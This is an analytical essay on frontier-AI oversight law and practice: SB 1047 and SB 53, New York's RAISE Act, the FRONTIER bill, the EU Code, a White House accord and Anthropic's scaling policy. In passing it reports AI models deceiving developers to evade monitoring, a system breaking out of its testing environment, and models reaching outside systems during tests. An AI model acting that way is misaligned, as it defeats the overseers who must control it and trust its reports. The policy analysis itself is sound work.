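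Wiener's legal argument was stronger. Even under Andreessen Horowitz's reading of the law, a prosecutor would have to prove that the officer knew the relevant facts, which protects someone who failed to foresee a misuse. If an officer swore that staff had run the cyberattack tests with the model's tools switched on, knowing that they had been off, a prosecutor could prove it from the test logs and the officer's emails. But if the officer swore that the safeguards were unlikely to fail, the prosecutor would have to prove that the officer privately believed otherwise. The perjury clause would therefore have mattered mostly for statements of fact.

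The firm made a stronger argument about how companies would behave. It predicted that lawyers would advise officers to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less useful, and it cited research on financial disclosures in which analysts made worse decisions once disclosures passed a certain volume. The part of the certificate describing what the officer had read and checked would have been harder to pad.

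Andreessen Horowitz also complained that no government had ever made software developers swear to the risks of their products before selling them. This complaint applied more to the April exemption than to the July text, which allowed the first certificate to come up to 30 days after release.

Some objections applied even without the threat of prison. House Science Committee Democrats wrote in a letter about the bill that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry it out were "significantly underdeveloped". An officer certifying that the company took reasonable care in testing would have had little to judge that care against. The bill would have had courts consider, among other things, how the company's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. This comparison would have given an officer a benchmark, but a poor one if the whole industry tested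 badly.

### What was left after the amendment

In August, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amended bill imposed no new criminal liability, and that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would apply to the statements. Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training, because testing is iterative and they might not be able to choose every test in advance. Instead, they had to record the tests they ran before release, so an officer would be signing for work already done.

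The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that potential misreadings of the text had influenced the final version.

Another amendment probably mattered more to a careless signer than the loss of the perjury clause. It let the attorney general seek civil penalties from a developer only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or $20 million and $60 million for a model that took $200 million of computing. If an officer signed a false statement about a model that caused no harm or imminent threat, the attorney general could ask a court to order the company to comply, but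 the bill's main financial penalty would not apply. By contrast, New York's Department of Financial Services can penalise a company for a false cybersecurity filing even if no customers were harmed.

### SB 53: no signature, but a ban on false statements

Exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. The act does not require any officer to sign anything. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that it also lacks the outside audits included in earlier proposals.

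Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers, which use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how internal governance ensures that staff carry out these processes. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework.

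Instead of requiring a certificate, the law bans materially false or misleading statements. The ban covers any frontier developer's statements about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. For large developers, it also covers statements about compliance with their own frameworks, as ZwillGen explains. It applies to statements in reports, blog posts and interviews, whether or not anyone signed them. A developer could break the law by reporting an accurate cyberattack score without mentioning that testers had switched off the model's tools.

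The ban does not apply to a statement that was both "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement is not protected if an executive sincerely believes it but no reasonable person would make it on the evidence available, so the law reaches some carelessness that Section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley does not. But the penalty falls on the company. Legislators added the exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while amending the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. A $1 million penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue, although an official finding that it misled the public about catastrophic risk might do more damage. OpenAI already faces a complaint under SB 53.

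*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the objection that companies can avoid making false statements by saying less about catastrophic risk. The mandatory reports limit this, since a large developer can't stay silent about the assessments it must summarise. The objection is stronger for interviews and voluntary research posts, where a cautious lawyer might well recommend silence. A required certificate avoids this problem because the officer has to make the statement.

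### Incidents, internal use and the staff channel

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition is narrower than SB 1047's. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can be reportable before anyone is hurt, if the model does it to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. But SB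 53 would have required no incident report before the accident if Babcock & Wilcox's missing analyses, which the nuclear regulator treated as a defect, had concerned an AI model.

The law also covers risks from a company's internal use of its models, such as a model evading oversight while working on the company's own research. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office in writing. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The public therefore can't check the summaries, which need only cover assessments that the company chose to do.

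For defects in the testing itself, the most useful part of SB 53 is the anonymous reporting channel that large developers must provide to employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and any action taken. At least quarterly, it must share the disclosures and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

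Sarbanes-Oxley sets no such timetable for anonymous complaints. Under SB 53, a tester who reports in January that managers released a model without the review their framework requires can expect the board to receive the report by about the end of March. That is a long time if the model is already public, and the law does not require the directors to act on the report.

The channel also has gaps. Legislators dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the Assembly's analysis, whereas SB 1047 would have covered them. An employee may also struggle to describe a poor test as a violation if it complies with the company's framework, and would instead have to argue that it created a substantial danger.

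### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Before either state's bill was final, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* contrasted New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with California's 15 days. New York later moved much of its bill closer to California's SB 53 but kept the shorter deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she described the 72 hours as running from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that takes three weeks to decide what happened could therefore report later in New York than in California, where the 15 days run from discovery.

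New York's attorney general can sue large developers that fail to report or that make false statements. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a company that repeatedly misleads the state risks larger fines than in California. New York's act does not include a whistleblower channel like California's, so AI staff rely on the state's general labour law.

New York is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services to administer the RAISE Act, assess large developers and publish yearly reports. Governor Hochul's summary of the act did not mention a yearly certificate like the one the department requires for cybersecurity. But the department's staff know how to compare a company's claims with its records, and the department has seen companies fill in a certificate without fixing the underlying problem. Legislators could build on that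 experience if they later want AI developers to certify their compliance.

### Illinois and outside auditors

Illinois's SB 315 includes the outside audit that California dropped. From 2028, developers must have an annual independent audit that addresses their internal controls and the senior personnel responsible for compliance. These topics closely resemble those of the audit report in SB 1047.

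An auditor who looks only at test results can miss why a dangerous model was approved. One who examines controls and senior staff can ask whether the head of safety can delay a launch, whether anyone has ever overruled her, and whether she reports to the person whose revenue depends on the release. The answers are mostly in organisation charts, minutes and emails, so auditors can reach useful findings without first settling what a perfect cyberattack test looks like.

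Auditors will still need criteria for deciding when a control is inadequate, as accountants have in COSO and the definition of a material weakness. Without them, two auditors could examine the same AI developer, describe the same faults, and disagree about whether the controls work. Unless Congress overrides the state laws first, Illinois's requirement will start in 2028, which leaves some time to develop shared criteria.

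Two California bills also dealt with third-party assessment. Under SB 813, private bodies would assess AI developers, and under AB 1405, AI auditors would enrol with the state. Published accounts conflict on whether each bill became law, so it is unsafe to cite either as enacted or failed.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic (society-wide) risks and to report serious incidents without undue delay. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

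The safety and security chapter has no officer certificate. Instead, companies commit to dividing up responsibility for systemic risk in a way that resembles the three lines of defence. The Code offers a model arrangement, which companies can adopt to be presumed compliant:

- a board committee or another independent body oversees the process;
- executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates;
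- at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work, and must not be in charge of the business activities that create the risk;
- someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the process is adequate.

The third of these roles would suit an officer who has to certify safety evaluations. A chief risk officer who isn't responsible for launching products has less reason to overlook a weak test than a head of product does. Internal audit would then check the chief risk officer's work. The arrangement does not specify how much power the monitoring executive has, so a company could appoint one whom nobody listens to.

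Companies that sign must also give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the European market. A company that has acted in good faith and sends an interim report can take up to 15 more business days to submit the full one. The report explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable, what conditions would undermine that reasoning, and how the company decided to proceed. It also includes the evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who reads the samples could notice that a model had no tools in a cyberattack test, even if the summary left this out.

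If a company later has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasoning has been materially undermined, it must update the Model Report. The Code's examples include developments suggesting that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. So if staff discover in May that they ran an important test wrongly in March, the company may have to correct the record with the regulator, even if the model has caused no incident. No AI law passed in the United States provides such a direct route from a flawed evaluation to a regulator. The weak point is timing, because the company has a "reasonable" time to complete the update and then another five business days to give it to the AI Office.

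The Code sets stricter deadlines for reporting incidents. After becoming aware that its model was involved, a company must send a first report within 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model's weights), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must send further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Unlike California's law, the Code requires companies to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is injured.

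Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties under the Act. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company for intentional or negligent violations, including giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that is $600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in California or New York.

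| Question | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Rules that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does an officer sign for compliance? | Yes, yearly and after first use or release | California and the EU Code: no |
| What happens if a statement is false? | Perjury in drafts up to July 2024; later, existing law on false documents | California: up to $1 million, unless made in good faith and reasonable. New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million. EU: fines for misleading the Commission |
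| Does an outside auditor check the company? | Yearly from 2026 | Illinois: yearly from 2028 |
| How fast must a company report an incident? | 72 hours | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours. EU Code: 2 to 15 days |
| How do staff concerns reach the board? | Anonymous channel, shared quarterly with officers and directors | California: the same, but without contractors |
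| Must a company report a flawed test found after release? | Only if it amounted to a critical failure of controls that raised the risk | California: no specific duty. EU Code: yes, by updating the Model Report, if it materially undermines the case for release |

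## The FRONTIER bill and the White House Accord

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would replace the main state laws on frontier AI with national rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes a cosponsor, Erin Houchin, who pointed to an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and said that such incidents shouldn't stay behind closed doors. The bill was still before Congress in late October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

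The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as California's. The heavier duties depend on a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A *large* developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, while a *very large* developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. California's revenue threshold is $500 million a year, so the federal bill could cover a laboratory that spends billions but earns little.

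### A yearly audit against the company's own rules

Section 4 would require every large developer to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which would leave companies less room to write rules too loose to violate.

The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and recommend improvements. The auditor would also have to assess the developer's internal controls and the power of its senior safety staff, as SB 1047 would have required.

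The auditor could see unredacted records and question staff, but the developer could limit note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The lead auditor would sign the report to certify the results. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

This audit could show that staff had followed the process, but it would provide little evidence of whether the process could catch a dangerous model, because the auditor checks compliance with the developer's own framework. For very large developers, Section 5 therefore adds an assessment of whether the framework is good enough.

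### What an independent verifier would look for

A very large developer would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would assess the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards, including for models used only by the developer's own staff. It would report at least every six months and could ask for access to any records, staff or systems it reasonably needed. If the developer materially restricted that access, the report would have to describe the restriction.

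Each report would have to include any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" in achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. The bill doesn't define any of the three terms. In accounting, a material weakness is the most serious grade of deficiency, and the grade determines whether investors are told about it. Under the bill, all three kinds of finding go to the same people in the same report, so mislabeling a finding wouldn't keep it from the government. The harder problem is deciding what is serious enough to report. One IVO might report a missing signature on a test log as a deficiency, while another might ignore it.

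The bill defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

This is an odd standard for judging a control. An accountant doesn't grade a company's invoice checks more leniently because its product is useful. But an IVO would have to weigh, for example, a small chance of a biological attack against expected medical discoveries, and a developer could defend weak safeguards by predicting larger benefits. Two IVOs could agree on every fact about the testing and still disagree about whether it had a reportable weakness.

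Each licence applicant would also propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they are adequate. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments, and those rules could define the three terms.

The licensing rules would encourage IVOs to report too much. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, unless it could show that it had reported the relevant weakness, that it had recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer's failure to make them was to blame. A cautious IVO would list every weakness it could think of, as Andreessen Horowitz predicted officers would do with risks under California's SB 1047. A developer that received 200 unranked findings might struggle to see which few mattered.

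### The reporting clock

The IVO would have to send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Once the report was final, the developer would have no chance to settle the matter privately, whereas a company can do so when its auditor finds a likely illegal act. Staff may be less candid with an assessor they know reports to the government.

Under the bill, the IVO would also send a supplemental report between the regular ones if new information, new model abilities or a material change to a model showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, that recommended corrections were no longer enough, or that something the developer had told the government was inaccurate or misleading.

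| Step | After a regular report | After a supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the developer | At least every 6 months | Within 7 days of deciding that earlier findings or statements no longer hold |
| Developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do | 14 days after receiving the report | 7 days after receiving the report |
| IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate | 7 days after receiving the developer's answer | 7 days after receiving the developer's answer |
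| Developer reports to the Under Secretary, including the IVO's opinion | 30 days after receiving the report | 21 days after receiving the report |
| Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | 30 days after receiving the report | Not required |

Suppose an IVO reports on 1 June that testers ran the cyberattack tests with the model's tools switched off. The developer must answer by 15 June, and the IVO must give its opinion by 22 June at the latest. The Under Secretary must have the developer's account of the findings and the IVO's opinion of the proposed repair by 1 July.

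The public would get less information. The developer would have to publish a redacted version of the IVO's report, but the IVO's later opinion on the repair would go only to the developer and the Under Secretary. Readers might therefore learn in July that the tests were faulty without learning that the IVO considered the repair inadequate. Officials who thought a redaction too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it.

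If the IVO concluded that a model posed an *imminent* catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the company to suspend training, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, renewable if the Secretary made a new finding. The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to act on a referral.

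### Problems that would not start the clock

All of these deadlines run from something the IVO has concluded or sent. If a tester discovers in March that staff ran an important evaluation wrongly in January, the bill doesn't require her to tell the IVO or anyone else. The developer must answer the IVO's requests for information but doesn't have to volunteer any. Under the nuclear rules, by contrast, the deadline runs from when someone at the supplier documents the deviation.

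The developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning facts that give it a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The definition is wider than California's because it includes theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt, but it doesn't include a badly run test.

The bill also doesn't specify who inside the company must see the IVO's report. The report goes to "the developer", which could mean the board, the chief executive or a compliance manager. If the chief executive has approved a release against the advice of the safety staff, the independent directors may need the report most, but the bill doesn't mention them.

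The bill does not plainly require a developer to make the repairs that an IVO recommends. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO must say whether that is enough. If the IVO finds it insufficient, the Under Secretary learns of the disagreement and can order another assessment to check the corrections. The Under Secretary's rules must specify when corrective action is mandatory, so a developer's obligations would depend largely on how strict those rules were.

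### Signatures from the auditors only

The lead partner at the IVO would sign every report, certifying that it is accurate, that it omits no material information, that the IVO is qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the rules. This certification resembles the one a chief executive signs under Sarbanes-Oxley, but it omits the phrase "based on the officer's knowledge", and the signer works for the assessor. No officer of the developer would sign anything under Sections 4 and 5, not even the report to the Under Secretary on what the company will do about its weaknesses. The developer would have to register three contacts with the Under Secretary, but only to answer inquiries.

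The company itself would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. The penalty would apply to a material misrepresentation or omission in the developer's response to an IVO report, even if unintentional. For the public report that accompanies a new model, the bill bans only statements the developer knows to be inaccurate or misleading.

Anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order, or directed someone else to violate it, could go to prison for up to 10 years. This is the only criminal penalty executives would face under the bill. It would cover an executive who kept a suspended model running, but not one who approved a false account of the company's testing, though the general federal law against lying to the government might still apply.

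A licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be found guilty of it. Because the exception covers only death and serious injury, a company that lost billions in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO.

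Without immunity, few firms might apply for a licence, because a small assessor could hardly buy insurance against a disaster costing billions. However, investors can sue an accounting firm that knowingly or recklessly approves false accounts, and that threat gives its partners a reason to resist a client. An IVO that made a false statement would risk its licence but not the bill's fines, which apply to developers. The risk of losing the licence would therefore have to provide most of the discipline, and the government might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three IVOs existed.

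### What would happen to the state laws

Section 9 would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws Section 9 targets. Trahan argues that developers need "a single, clear national standard", and another sponsor, Scott Peters, contrasts the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork".

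The section would probably also prevent a state from requiring a developer's officers to certify its safety evaluations. A certificate sent to the state would disclose how the company tests its models and manages catastrophic risk, and the ban on disclosure rules covers that. The ban on auditing rules seems not to apply, because it covers only certification "by a person other than its developer". Under the bill, New York couldn't easily extend its cybersecurity certificate to frontier AI, and the bill itself doesn't require officers to certify safety evaluations.

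California's anonymous channel for staff might survive, because it concerns complaints inside the company. The federal bill has no equivalent. It would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, but the Under Secretary would have to read only reports from developers.

### The White House Accord

Six companies accepted a similar scheme of checks, but without a regulator, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The signatories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), were President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Several of the companies had recently disclosed that their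 models had reached outside systems during tests.

The Accord is about a page long, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to computer systems;
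- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and outside auditors, and makes sure that someone fixes the problems they find.

The board committee is the Accord's main advantage over the FRONTIER bill. A safety team that found a faulty test could report to directors whose bonuses didn't depend on the launch, if the company interpreted "independent" as strictly as Sarbanes-Oxley does for audit committees. But the Accord doesn't define "independent", specify what counts as a problem, or set deadlines for reporting and fixing one. The internal team's job is also ambiguous, and if its members repair the controls themselves, they will later be checking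 their own work.

The government has no right to see any of these reports. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document creates no legal duty, sets no penalties, and names no agency to supervise compliance. The Federal Trade Commission has sued companies that broke public promises about privacy, so a signatory that falsely claimed to have commissioned an audit might face a similar case, but a company that commissioned a weak audit would be much harder to catch.

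The signatories wrote that it may "make sense" over time to turn the commitments into law, but that they would carry them out regardless. Crowell & Moring note that the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, and that models have become much more powerful since. The firm also sees an antitrust risk in the promise to meet regularly and set standards, because plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A company worried about such a lawsuit might be reluctant to agree with its rivals on what makes a safety test adequate, although auditors need that agreement.

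### Deadlines set in December

On 3 December, officials met the six companies and announced dates for putting the Accord into practice. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

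The auditors would start work a month before the companies had settled the standards for the controls, which is an awkward order. The White House also described the auditor's task as monitoring "model safety", whereas under the Accord the auditor assesses whether the controls work. The difference could matter a good deal, because a firm that tested a model and found nothing dangerous would have monitored model safety even if it had never checked whether the developer's staff had skipped a required review.

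OpenAI's November agreements let four outside assessors examine its models but, as thezvi objected, the assessors don't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. On his reading, OpenAI would need another auditor, or broader terms for these four, to meet the Accord's commitment on outside assessment.

The companies may face firmer expectations in early 2027. On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, until about the start of February.

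### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Under both the bill and the Accord, the developer hires the people who check it. Supporters can point out that public companies have paid their own auditors for decades. The National Law Review article argues that the outside assessor is the most interesting part of the Accord, because management should not be the only judge of whether its own controls work. It also argues that AI companies know things about their systems that regulators may not, and that detailed government rules could quickly become outdated.

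The bill tries to keep money from influencing the findings. A developer and its yearly auditor may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. An IVO would have to disclose its funding and convince the Under Secretary that it was independent of the AI industry. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent and whether there were enough of them.

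The Accord has no such protections. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't say who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could give an evaluator a narrow task and publish a favourable report that customers mistook for approval of the whole system. It could also hire the firm that helped design its controls to assess them. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, work to defined criteria, and have their work independently reviewed. She runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would probably gain from rules that favoured established firms, but her criticism is easy to confirm by reading the Accord.

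The FRONTIER bill addresses part of this criticism, but its protections are weaker when an IVO has few clients. Only a handful of companies could meet the very large threshold. If an IVO had three clients of similar size, losing one would cost it a third of its income, even though no fee depended on a particular finding. Because IVOs could use different methods, a developer could also pick the one most likely to approve its safeguards.

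Sarbanes-Oxley dealt with this problem by giving independent directors, instead of management, the power to hire and pay the auditor. The bill doesn't say who in the company chooses the IVO. The Accord has a board committee oversee the auditors' reports, but doesn't explicitly let it hire or dismiss the auditors. Adding that power would be a small change, and it would take the choice away from the executives who most want the model to pass.

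One rival proposal from 2026 is for a body modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Another from that year is for a body modelled on FINRA, which American brokerages must join and pay for. A brokerage can't replace its FINRA examiners with more lenient ones, so a similar AI body could be funded by industry fees without depending on any one developer's goodwill.

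## Anthropic: who approves a release and how process failures were disclosed

When Anthropic signed the Accord, it already had rules on who decides whether a model is safe enough to use or release. Its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It gives the final decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy.

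### Who decides and who hears about it

The policy works mainly through Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each covers all the company's public models, along with any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft, which colleagues check for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with this criticism and any comments from outsiders, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for further development or release can go ahead.

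They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The directors and trustees therefore normally see staff objections only after the decision.

Anthropic might conclude that AI developers together are imposing a high risk on the world, but that its own models add little to that risk because rivals have similar ones. If that reasoning plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the reasoning played a major part.

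Many releases fall between Risk Reports. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis of its risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant development and release decisions.

Staff can raise suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name, with the Responsible Scaling Officer or with at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, a board member must be among the recipients. The other recipients matter because the officer also approves decisions and interprets the rules.

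Anthropic must investigate promptly, document its findings, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not confirm. If it confirms a report that involves a "material safety risk", it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not grade reports this way, but Anthropic's policy defines neither "material" nor "promptly". Since February 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026). An informal route might have helped at Babcock & Wilcox, where a supervisor wanted documentation before he would file a concern.

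The policy requires the two officers to approve a Risk Report but not to sign any statement about it. thezvi mentions in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company has filed to sell shares to the public. Once it is listed, Amodei will have to certify every quarterly and annual report under Sarbanes-Oxley, as well as the company's controls. The officers' duties to investors would then contrast oddly with their duties under the policy.

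### What version 3.0 changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or releasing models without adequate safeguards. If it could not put stricter safeguards in place immediately, the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required it to act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime.

Version 3.0 dropped the pledge on 24 February. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't commit the company to following those recommendations on its own.

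The remaining commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research on a large scale, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must hold back until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must match them. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

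thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The change also makes compliance harder to certify usefully. Under the old rule, an officer could have stated that the required safeguards were in place before release, and an auditor could have checked. Now the officer would first have to know how far competitors had got, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to judge this.

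Version 3.0 also introduced the Risk Reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these let Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. The new version also added the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that the company grades itself on. In February, for example, it set a goal of becoming, by 1 January 2027, as good at finding ways around its own safeguards as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October. Readers can check the target and the date, but have to trust the company's comparison of its own results with the outsiders'.

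Anthropic must commission an outside review of a Risk Report in only two situations. One is when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge its conclusions. The other, added in version 3.2 in April, is when the Trust requests a review. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

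Anthropic announced in November that it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If this means a model has crossed the research threshold, a heavily redacted Risk Report would now require outside review.

About once a year, a third party also has to check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The check doesn't assess whether those procedures led to good decisions, and the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

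A breach of the policy does not necessarily break the law. Anthropic deals with statutes such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Thezvi reports that one complaint from Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047, is that the company's legal framework contains no binding provisions on the internal use of models.

### Late and incomplete tests in 2024

In October 2024, when Anthropic replaced the first version of the policy, it listed four ways in which it had fallen short of it:

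- staff had finished the latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline;
- they had replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without first amending the policy, which one reading of the text required;
- some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers;
- in one domain, staff had not designed the tests to provide the safety margin that the policy specified, which was meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous.

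Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. That is probably true of the three-day delay, but the missing techniques are more worrying because a model tested without them can look less capable than it is, as in the hypothetical case of the tester who switched off the model's tools. The company's internal report on the model's capabilities disclosed these gaps, so anyone who read it before making a decision would have known about them.

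Anthropic's remedy for three of the four failures included changing the policy. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, resolved the ambiguity about replacing tests, and acknowledged that its methods could not give a confident safety margin. It had a reasonable argument for the longer interval, since hurried tests are often worse, but a deadline doesn't constrain a company much if the company can extend it after missing it.

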